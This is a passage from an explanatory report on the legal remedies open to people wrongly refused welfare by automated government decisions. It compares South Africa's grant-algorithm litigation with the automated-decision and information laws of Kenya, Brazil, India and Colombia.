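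Punishing individuals is difficult even in states with strong capacity. Australia set up a royal commission that could compel witnesses and documents, and its 2023 report named ministers and officials. The public service then found that 12 people had broken its code of conduct, but it couldn't penalise those who had already left. In February 2025, the national anti-corruption commission reversed its decision not to investigate six people the royal commission had referred to it. The Dutch cabinet resigned two months before a scheduled election, and the same prime minister returned to office afterwards.

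A country with a weak auditor and no money for a long inquiry would probably find out even less about who knew what. South Africa is a poor test of this, because its judges, journalists and campaigners are stronger than its welfare databases.

### Which laws could a wrongly refused person use?

Several countries have laws that deal directly with automated decisions. Whether they help depends largely on who can enforce them.

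| Country | What the law offers | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Limits on decisions based solely on automated profiling, and a right to reasons for administrative decisions | Information Regulator, courts |
| Kenya | Written notice of a solely automated decision, and a right to have it reconsidered | Data Protection Commissioner, courts |
| Brazil | Review of a solely automated decision, and information about its criteria | National data protection authority, courts |
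| India | A duty to use accurate data, but no specific right against automated decisions | Data Protection Board, courts |
| Colombia | A constitutional right to public information, including about algorithms | Any judge, through a quick petition |

Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026), who represent the AI governance group that joined the appeal, cite section 71 of South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act in *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights*. Section 71 applies to decisions that significantly affect a person and that a computer makes alone, based on a profile of that person. One exception covers decisions made under a law that protects the person's interests, for example by letting her make representations. The state might argue that adding up one month's deposits isn't a profile, or that the process for appealing grant decisions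 is protection enough. The second argument would be hard to make because that process excludes new evidence.

Twala based his decision on the constitutional rights to equality and social security rather than on section 71, so he could consider the income limit and the online form as well as the software. He also accepted a case that organisations had brought in the public interest. This matters because hardly any recipient of a R370 monthly grant could afford to sue over it.

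Mark Gaffley, the group's legal director, wrote in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful but need monitoring. Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026) includes the right to just administrative action among the rights at stake. Under South African law, a person can ask for written reasons for a decision that harms them. If the agency doesn't give those reasons in time, a court presumes that it had no good reason unless the agency proves otherwise. This rule predates the grant and wasn't written for computers, but it gives agencies a strong motive to make sure they can explain an algorithm's output.

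Kenya's 2019 law is clearer than South Africa's about notice. An agency must tell a person in writing when it has made a significant decision about them by computer alone, and the person can then ask for a new decision that isn't solely automated. Kenyan courts have also been willing to stop government projects. In 2021 the High Court halted the rollout of a national digital identity card because the government had not first assessed the risks to people's data.

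Brazilian law gives people the right to have an automated decision reviewed, but in 2019 the president vetoed a requirement that a human do the reviewing. An agency could therefore argue that running the case through a second program is enough. The data protection authority can audit a system for discrimination if its owner cites commercial secrecy in refusing to explain it. The authority can order public bodies to stop using the data, but it cannot fine them. The lack of fines matters less than it seems, because fining a public body only moves money from one part of the state to another, as happened when the Dutch data protection authority fined the Dutch tax administration millions of euros.

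India's data protection law of 2023 does not mention a right to human review, and most of its duties begin only in May 2027, under the timetable the government published in November 2025. The food security law of 2013 would have been more useful to Bee. It provides for a grievance officer in each district and lets a state food commission fine an official up to ₹5,000 for ignoring that officer's recommendation without good reason. The fine is small, but the official pays it personally, and it applies to an official who knows that the record is wrong and does nothing. It works only where a state has appointed active grievance officers and a commission willing to impose it.

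In ruling T-067 of 2025, Colombia's Constitutional Court ordered the authorities to release the source code of CoronApp, the government's pandemic health app, after they had refused a citizen's request for it. The court treated transparency about public algorithms as part of the right to information. The citizen had used a *tutela*, a petition that anyone can file without a lawyer and that a judge must normally decide within ten days. An official who disobeys the resulting order can personally be fined or detained for up to six months.

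But the ruling concerns information, and source code would not have got Sibya her grant back. She already knew that R1,000 had gone into her account and that the agency had called it income. She needed somebody who could look at a receipt for her mother's burial and restore the payment.
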